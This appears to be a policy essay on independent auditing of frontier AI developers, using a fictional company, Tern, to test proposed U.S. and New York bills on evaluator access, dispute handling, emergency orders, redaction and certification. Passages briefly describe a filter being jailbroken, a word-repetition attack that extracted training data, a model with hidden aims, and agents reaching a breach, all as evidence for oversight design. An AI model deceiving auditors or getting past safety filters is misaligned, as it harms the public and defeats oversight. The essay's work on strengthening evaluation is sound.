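*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which rank audits by how much confidence they justify. The paper is associated with the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that Brundage founded after leaving OpenAI. At level 1, which matches the best current practice, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and take much of what the company tells them on trust. At level 2, they look more broadly at the company and use more non-public information. The paper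 proposes level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Level 4 is continuous verification that should work even if the company is trying to deceive its auditors.

The assurance levels are useful because a list of what an evaluator saw can be misleading. Tern could give an IVO deep access but little assurance by letting it inspect weights for an afternoon while Tern chose which model to load and hid a more dangerous one. METR's team at Anthropic probably has more than level 1 requires, but it still relies on the company to disclose which models and systems exist. To reach level 4, it would need ways to find them independently, such as through a chip supplier's or cloud provider's records.

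Nobody has yet shown that level 4 is practical for a large AI company. A law could start by requiring each evaluator to state its assurance level and which claims it accepted without checking. Tern's customers would then know that an evaluator reporting at level 1 had assumed Tern was honest.

Evaluators also cannot always know in advance what to ask for. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are currently too imprecise to verify cleanly. She proposes that outsiders investigate as scientists do, forming hypotheses about risk and gathering evidence to test them. Cotra took part in METR's work on the Hugging Face break-in, which began with about 285 transcripts and needed many more. A compliance auditor can often work from a fixed list of records because Tern's promises define the task, but an investigator needs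 the right to ask for more as the evidence comes in.

### What the bills promise

The July FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, would give two kinds of examiner timely access to records, staff, systems and other information "reasonably necessary" for their work. Each kind has separate access rules, which differ on how a developer could restrict that access.

| | Compliance auditor | IVO judging adequacy |
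|---|---|---|
| Reasons for security rules | Trade secrets and business information, cybersecurity, national security, public safety | Trade secrets and business information |
| Limit on those rules | None stated | Reasonable and "narrowly tailored" |
| Examples in the text | On-site review; restrictions on taking notes, copying, keeping or removing material | None |
| Duty to report limits on access | None stated, though the report must describe what the auditor reviewed | Must describe any material limit |

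The looser rules for compliance audits could let developers restrict auditors too much. If Tern let its auditor read thousands of test logs but not take notes, the auditor could hardly check whether the logs supported the published score. The auditor should at least be able to keep working notes in a safe on Tern's premises. The IVO rule, by contrast, is too strict on developers. Read literally, it would not let Tern impose security measures on a file that could help someone make a pathogen unless the file was also a business secret. Congress could add public safety and national security to the permitted reasons for such measures, and apply the "narrowly tailored" test to restrictions on both auditors and IVOs.

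The bill's access rules do not mention weights, activations or versions without safeguards, though "systems" might cover all of them. An IVO could strengthen its claim to access by describing the tests that need them in its licence application. If the Under Secretary of Commerce approved that plan, Tern would find it harder to argue that the access was unnecessary.

New York State Assembly bill A. 11636 would leave more of the decision to regulators. A verifier could see everything the developer had submitted to the state office, unredacted copies of the developer's published documents and any other "materials reasonably necessary". The office would have until 1 July 2028 to set the level of access by regulation, and would also have to protect trade secrets and cybersecurity. It would review its rules every year, so it could add access to a new kind of log without waiting for the legislature.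 However, verifiers might begin work before the rules existed. The bill also uses the word "materials", where the federal text expressly includes staff and systems, so Tern could argue that its verifier had no right to interview anyone.

A good rule would combine the two approaches. The statute would give evaluators a broad right to information, and the regulator would publish the minimum access required for each activity. Compliance auditors would rarely need the model's weights. An IVO judging Tern's filter would need a version of the model without the filter, and one judging whether the model had hidden aims would need the raw reasoning, training records and a way to study activations.

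#### Who settles a refusal?

Suppose Tern refuses to let its IVO see the logs from internal cybersecurity tests, saying they would reveal how it trains its models. Under the FRONTIER Act, the IVO would have to describe any material limit in its report. It could also refer the refusal to the Attorney General and to state attorneys general who had chosen to take part. These officials could sue for a penalty of up to $1 million a day and an order giving the IVO access to the logs.

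These are strong powers, but they would be slow and awkward to use. A judge would have to decide whether the logs were reasonably necessary, and the decision might come after the next six-monthly report was due. An IVO with only two clients might also not want to sue one of them. The bill has a quicker procedure for disputes over redactions, which the Under Secretary reviews within 30 days of a request, but it has none for disputes over access. Extending it to access disputes would be a small change, though a two-week deadline would suit evaluations better.

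A. 11636 has no dispute procedure either, though the state office could perhaps create one when it writes its access rules. The state's Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for a developer's first failure to comply and up to $3 million for each later one.

Company auditors can qualify their opinion, or decline to give one, if a client withholds evidence they need. American securities regulators generally do not accept accounts from a listed company whose auditor has declined, so withholding evidence hurts the company. The FRONTIER Act would only require the IVO to mention the limit on its evidence, so Tern might still receive a favourable finding with a caveat late in the report. Congress could forbid a favourable finding on any subject where the IVO lacked essential evidence.

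Sometimes the developer will have a good reason to refuse. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows a country to limit what inspectors see during a challenge inspection, but the country must then make every reasonable effort to resolve their concern in another way. Tern could similarly offer logs with the training details removed, and the Under Secretary would decide whether they were good enough. No country has requested a challenge inspection, so nobody knows how well that rule would work in practice.

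### Secrets worth keeping

The strongest case for restricting evaluators' access concerns the model's weights, because a thief who copies them has the model permanently. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, identified 38 ways to attack weights, and every outsider with a login is another possible target. An evaluator that worked for all five of the largest developers would be an especially attractive target.

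Trade secrets are harder to separate from evidence about risk. Anthropic says it cannot publish some safety information, either because it would help malicious actors or because it is commercially sensitive, such as details of computing and training. But an evaluator who wants to know how much AI is speeding up a company's research has to look at that research. In November, METR could describe its overall conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. A law that exempted all trade secrets from access would therefore keep evaluators from seeing some of the most important evidence.

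Test results can also be dangerous. The 31 requests that got past Tern's filter, together with the model's answers, would be useful to a criminal. Tests of a model's nuclear knowledge also involve classified information, so a government tester may be able to give Tern a verdict without showing Tern's staff the answers behind it.

There are several ways to protect such material and still let an evaluator work.

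- **On-site review.** In American patent cases, experts often read a rival company's source code on a computer with no network connection, in a locked room. Tern could do the same with its training records. This is slow, and an evaluator who needs to run large tests will also need Tern's computers.
- **Secure remote access.** The evaluator sends a test program to Tern's servers, where it runs on the model, and only the results come back. The weights never leave Tern. But Tern could read the test and train its next model on the questions, so a neutral host might have to keep both sides' secrets.
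- **Clearances.** Officials can check evaluators' backgrounds and admit them to classified work. This can take many months, so the government would need to start well before the first assessment was due.
- **Confidential annexes.** The FRONTIER Act would let a developer leave sensitive material out of an assessment's public version, but the Under Secretary and the Attorney General could ask for the full report and its supporting evidence. Documents given to the Under Secretary would be exempt from freedom of information requests. The government would then hold several companies' secrets in one place and would have to guard them well.

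In 2024, Casper and colleagues similarly proposed combining technical, physical and legal protections to allow deeper access. These methods weaken the argument that scrutiny and security are incompatible, at least for a few evaluators whom the developer knows and can supervise. Six METR staff working on Anthropic's own hardware probably pose less risk than the same people copying files to their own office. But Anthropic can also observe their work more easily, so evaluators in this position should have somewhere private to discuss their findings.

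### Researchers without a contract

Many useful discoveries come from people no developer has hired. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, it eventually started printing passages from its training data, including people's contact details (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*). They extracted thousands of passages for about $200, then told OpenAI privately and waited 90 days before publishing.

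Researchers who do such work take a risk, because a company's terms of use may forbid attempts to get around its safeguards. The company could close their accounts during a study or threaten to sue under laws against computer hacking. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposed two protections. With a legal safe harbour, a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its rules for reporting flaws. With a technical one, it also agrees not to suspend their accounts for that research. Hundreds of researchers and others signed an open letter in support.

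Researchers need protection from both lawsuits and loss of access, because a promise not to sue doesn't help much if the company can shut out anyone whose findings it dislikes. Some companies already give trusted researchers special access, but they choose those researchers themselves. Longpre and colleagues propose that independent bodies, such as universities, help decide who qualifies, or that suspended researchers get a fair way to appeal.

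A criminal caught attacking a filter could claim to be a researcher. Safe harbours in computer security address this by protecting only researchers who avoid harming users, take no more data than they need to prove the flaw, and report it promptly. Those conditions work well for a fault like the repeated word, but less well for biological weapons, because someone who has received dangerous instructions can't give them back. For such topics, Tern could reasonably require researchers to register beforehand and use a monitored account.

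Since 2022, the Justice Department's policy has been not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The policy does not prevent a company from suing researchers, and it is unclear whether testing a chatbot for bias or dangerous advice counts as security research. Congress could settle both issues in a short statute.

Someone also has to receive the reports. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for standard flaw reports, AI company disclosure programmes that cover a wide range of flaws, and a way to pass reports on to everyone affected. Passing reports on matters because a trick that works on Tern's model often works on its rivals' models too. Researchers may now have to contact each company separately, and some companies may have no suitable address.

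The FRONTIER Act includes part of such a system. The Under Secretary would have to create a confidential channel through which any member of the public could report a critical safety incident, but the office would have to review only the reports from developers. The definition of an incident covers events such as stolen weights and loss of control of a model, so a researcher's discovery of a way past Tern's filter would probably not qualify. The sections on reporting and independent verification also do not protect that researcher from a lawsuit or a closed account.

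Outsiders with safe harbours could not replace evaluators inside the company, because they would see only the public interface. They could not have known, for example, that OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests without its monitors. But there could be thousands of them, with languages and specialities that an IVO lacks, and Tern could not choose them. An IVO could also use their reports. If outsiders had found ten ways past Tern's filter, the IVO could check whether the repairs had worked before using its own 80 hours to look for new ones.

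## What follows when an evaluator finds a problem?

Suppose the fictional Tern Labs has grown into the top tier of the FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House in July, and has given its IVO all the access the IVO requested. The IVO finds that outsiders can get dangerous virology advice past the filter on Tern's next model 31 times in 100. It recommends that Tern rebuild the filter and have it retested before releasing the model. Tern plans to release the model in ten days.

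| Day | What the bill requires | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The IVO sends its report to the Under Secretary of Commerce and to Tern at the same time | Both learn about the filter |
| 10 | Nothing | Tern releases the model |
| 14 | Tern tells the IVO in writing what it has done or intends to do | Tern promises a new filter within three months |
| 21 | The IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is adequate | The IVO objects that customers can get the advice in the meantime |
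| 30 | Tern files a response with the Under Secretary, including the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report | The model has been on sale for 20 days |

Tern has met every deadline. The bill expressly requires it to describe its plans, but not to make the repair. The Under Secretary would have to write rules on when corrective action is mandatory, so a duty to repair might come later. But the bill's list of penalized violations does not mention those rules.

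Tern could face a larger penalty for a missing signature than for the leaky filter. Its framework requires an executive to sign off on the release, and if the executive failed to do so, the company could owe up to $1 million for each day of the violation. But no clause plainly requires a developer to achieve the "acceptable levels" of risk mitigation that its IVO assesses.

This also limits what a court could do. An attorney general could seek an injunction, but a judge could enforce only duties Tern already had. If the model had scored above Tern's limit of 80 per cent on the virology test, a judge could have held Tern to its promise not to release the model, but Tern's framework sets no such limit for the filter.

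The Under Secretary could probably close this gap through the minimum requirements for frameworks. If every developer had to commit in its framework not to release a model while a serious finding remained open, the release on day 10 would break the law, and a court could stop it. This requirement would give an IVO considerable power over its client, so someone in government would have to settle disputed findings within days.

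Now suppose that on day 90 the IVO learns that Tern has moved the engineers building the new filter to another project. Tern's filing is no longer accurate, so the IVO must send a supplemental report within seven days. If it does so on day 97, Tern has until day 104 to answer, the IVO has seven more days to comment, and Tern must file with the Under Secretary by day 118. Tern can keep the model on sale throughout. The IVO must also send a supplemental report when one of its earlier recommendations would no longer be enough.

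### Emergency orders

If an IVO decides that a model's weak safeguards pose an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The bill defines the phrase as a "present or impending" catastrophic risk. Read literally, this requires only the risk, not the catastrophe itself, to be present or impending. Tern's filter would then qualify as soon as the model went on sale, as would almost any serious fault in a released model. On a narrower reading, the IVO would need some sign that an attack was coming, which it would rarely have. Congress could settle the matter by changing the test to whether someone could cause a catastrophe with the model in its current state.

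The Secretary would not have to act on the referral, but could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use in two stages.

1. A **provisional order** needs only a preliminary determination and lasts up to 45 days. Tern would normally get notice and a chance to fix the fault first, unless the danger left no time. It could request a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to hold the hearing and decide.
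2. A **final order** needs written findings of fact and lasts 90 days. The Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time, with new findings each time.

Tern could therefore lose the use of its model for up to 135 days before the first renewal. The Secretary could also issue a narrower order, such as one that let Tern keep selling the model to programmers but required the model to refuse all biology questions until the new filter passed a test. Unless the order provided otherwise, it would also cover modified copies, so Tern could not escape it by fine-tuning and renaming the model.

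Violating an order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day. A company that barely qualified for the top tier would earn about $4.6 million a day, so it could not defy an order for long. A company ten times as large could afford the fine, but anyone who wilfully violated an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

Tern could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington. No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. The Secretary could therefore mistakenly keep a harmless model off the market for more than six weeks before a judge looked at the evidence. That is a serious drawback, but the power would be of little use in an emergency if the Secretary had to wait for an ordinary lawsuit before using it.

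Even this procedure is too slow for some dangers. A referral may take up to 72 hours, about as long as OpenAI's agents took to get from their first new messages to the Hugging Face breach. Emergency orders work much better against a lasting weakness, such as Tern's filter, than against agents that are already attacking someone. The referral duty also applies only to IVOs, so a compliance auditor who found an equally bad filter at a middle-tier company would not have to refer it.

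### Who could stop a release?

Under the June draft, the Great American AI Act, an IVO that found a problem would have notified the federal Attorney General and participating state attorneys general, who could then have asked a court for an injunction, according to Fathom. In the same month, two leading developers published their own plans, which differ most on what should happen after an evaluator finds a problem.

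Anthropic (2026) proposed in its Advanced AI Framework that developers answer to the government as well as engage outside evaluators. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* lists "government authority to block or deter dangerous deployments" among the framework's elements. Fines would depend on a company's global revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared frontier models to airplanes and wanted the government to be able to reverse a release as well as block it, in an essay quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026).

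OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* calls for a durable federal framework, and the company's announcement, *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), proposes making CAISI the main federal institution for frontier safety. But according to Tech Jacks Solutions, CAISI could only evaluate models and recommend changes. The Institute for Security and Technology's commentary on the blueprint, also titled *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, confirms that OpenAI's proposed evaluator could not block a deployment.

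| Proposal | Who could stop a release | On what basis |
|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act draft | A court, at an attorney general's request | A violation or imminent threat reported by an IVO |
| FRONTIER Act | The Secretary of Commerce | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk |
| Anthropic's framework | The government | A significant risk of catastrophic harm |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Only the developer | CAISI's advice, which the developer could reject |

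The best argument for an advisory role is that officials make mistakes and may have political motives. A warning from CAISI would also embarrass a company that ignored it, but only if the public heard about it, and CAISI stopped publishing its safety findings in 2026. Tern could also decide that three months of sales were worth some bad publicity.

The government can interfere even without a formal blocking power. In the week that Anthropic published its framework, it cut off access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after the government ordered it to block foreign nationals from using them (Martin, 2026, *Anthropic cuts top-tier AI access after US foreigner ban*). The order cited national security and did not depend on an independent evaluator's finding. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the episode as part of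 a shift towards "ad hoc government control". Compared with such control, an emergency power that requires written findings, a hearing and an expiry date protects companies as well as the public.

The FRONTIER Act would make its emergency procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This might not have prevented the June order, because officials could give a different reason for a similar restriction.

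### What the public would learn

Tern would publish the summary of the IVO's findings and decide what to redact from the report. It could remove material only where reasonably necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, its "risk-prevention mechanisms", public safety, national security or personal privacy. It would also have to describe what kind of material it removed and why.

A filter is a risk-prevention mechanism, so Tern could try to black out almost everything the IVO had found. A reasonable redaction would hide the wording that got past the filter but still show that 31 requests in 100 got through. If Tern went further, only the Under Secretary, the Attorney General or a participating state attorney general could ask for a review. Journalists, customers and even the IVO could not. The Under Secretary would have 30 days from the request to decide, and could read the unredacted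 report in private. If a state attorney general asked for a review on day 31, the decision might not come until day 61.

The duty to publish also covers only the regular assessment reports, not the IVO's opinion of Tern's answer or any supplemental report. So a customer could read that the filter leaked, but might never learn that the IVO thought Tern's plan inadequate or that Tern had since abandoned it. The bill would make final emergency orders public, with redactions, but does not require the Secretary to publish provisional ones.

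A journalist could not get these documents under the Freedom of Information Act either, because the bill exempts assessment reports, summaries and supporting materials held by the Under Secretary. Companies may write more frankly if they know rivals will not read their answers. But the law already lets agencies withhold trade secrets and classified information, so the extra exemption mostly protects other material. Congress could limit the exemption to whatever a developer may redact from the public report, and require the IVO's opinions and supplemental reports to be published with the same redactions allowed.

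### Rewards for passing

Lawmakers have also considered rewarding companies that pass an evaluation. As first proposed in 2025, California's SB 813 would have let private bodies designated by the state's Attorney General certify AI models and applications. In lawsuits over injury or property damage, certification would have been an affirmative defence, so a defendant could have won despite being careless, unless it had engaged in intentional misconduct.

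The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this protection near-total immunity. It would have covered a model's users as well as its developer. In the committee's example, a company notices serious faults in certified driving software but puts cars that use it on the road anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have sued the company or the software's developer.

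The Consumer Attorneys of California pointed out that courts could already consider a company's compliance with good standards. The defence would therefore have mattered most when the certifier's standards were too low. Business groups opposed the bill for other reasons. The California Chamber of Commerce found terms such as "heightened care" unclear and doubted that the Attorney General's office had the technical expertise. TechNet, a technology trade group, preferred to build on established standards bodies. Both groups worried that the certifying bodies would leave out industry's views. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, hoped to become one of those bodies.

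In April 2025 the bill's author agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption that the developer of a certified model had taken due care. An injured person could have challenged it with evidence such as the 31 requests that got past Tern's filter. The presumption might have changed few cases, since people who sue for negligence normally have to prove carelessness anyway.

The signed law, as reproduced by GovBuddy, contains neither version. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The clause does not mention the audit's result, so if Tern brought up its audit, the injured family could bring up what the auditor found. A careful company still gets some credit for a rigorous audit, but plaintiffs can challenge a superficial audit. The FRONTIER Act legally protects the IVOs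 that write assessments, but it gives developers no legal protection for a favourable one.

#### Government contracts

Government purchasing could reward developers for getting evaluated without taking away anyone's right to sue. The Senate committee thought the trust of customers and government procurement officers might be enough reward for getting certified. For cloud computing, a federal programme called FedRAMP has generally required providers to get a security assessment, often by an accredited outside firm, before agencies could use their services. A similar rule for AI could require a recent adequacy assessment, and a developer that objected could give up federal contracts. The FRONTIER Act contains no such rule for federal agencies.

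A federal rule would be difficult to time. In California, a 2024 bill, SB 892, would have barred state agencies from buying automated decision systems until the state had adopted a purchasing standard. Governor Newsom vetoed it, citing delays and higher costs for projects already under way. A federal rule would face the same objection if it took effect before there were enough qualified evaluators. The rule should also cover the model Tern sells to the public, because Tern might offer agencies a version with a better filter and have only that version assessed.

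Purchasing power can also work against safety. According to Chatham House, a national security directive of 5 June 2026 told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. Unless the two policies were reconciled, Tern could pass its assessment and still lose a contract for refusing to drop a restriction it considered necessary for safety.

### Does a pass create false confidence?

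People may take fewer precautions with a model that has passed an evaluation. The California Senate Judiciary Committee feared that certified developers would adopt a "check-the-box" approach and do little beyond the minimum. The certificate in question came with legal protection, which removes one reason to stay careful. Without that protection, Tern would still have to worry about lawsuits, but its customers might be less careful anyway.

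Evaluation can make people less careful, and whether this cancels the benefit depends mostly on how good the evaluation is. Suppose five of every 100 models are dangerous, and developers fix every one that an evaluator catches. A rigorous evaluator catches four. If people then relax and the remaining model becomes twice as likely to do harm, it is as dangerous as two were before, so the public is still much safer than it was with all five. A superficial evaluator catches only one. If the other four each become 50 per cent more likely to do harm, they are as dangerous as six were before, and the public would have been safer with no evaluation.

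Customers cannot tell these two evaluators apart if both announce only that a model has "passed". It would be better for each to state what it did, which version of the model it evaluated, and the limits of its work.

| Activity | Wording that invites false confidence | Better wording |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance audit | "Tern has passed an independent safety audit." | "Tern kept the promises in its framework this year. We did not judge whether they were good enough." |
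| Adequacy assessment | "Experts have certified Tern's model as safe." | "We judged Tern's precautions against biological misuse adequate for version 4 as sold on 1 March. We did not see its training records." |
| Model testing | "Tern's filter blocks dangerous requests." | "Four specialists attacked the filter for 80 hours and found no general way past it. A more persistent attacker might find one." |

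Each statement should also have an expiry date and lapse early if Tern changes the model or its safeguards. Tern would prefer to use the shorter versions in its advertising, and the FRONTIER Act does little to stop it. The bill forbids material misrepresentations in the IVO's reports and in the response Tern files with the government, but not in the summary Tern publishes. General laws against deceptive advertising would still apply, though a summary can mislead without containing a false sentence. Congress could have the IVO write the summary and require Tern to link to it wherever it advertises the result.

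California's SB 813 requires a notice that publishing criteria for evaluators is not a state endorsement of any AI system. The notice will appear on the agency's website, where few of Tern's customers are likely to look. More of them would see it if it were on the first page of each report by a designated IVO.
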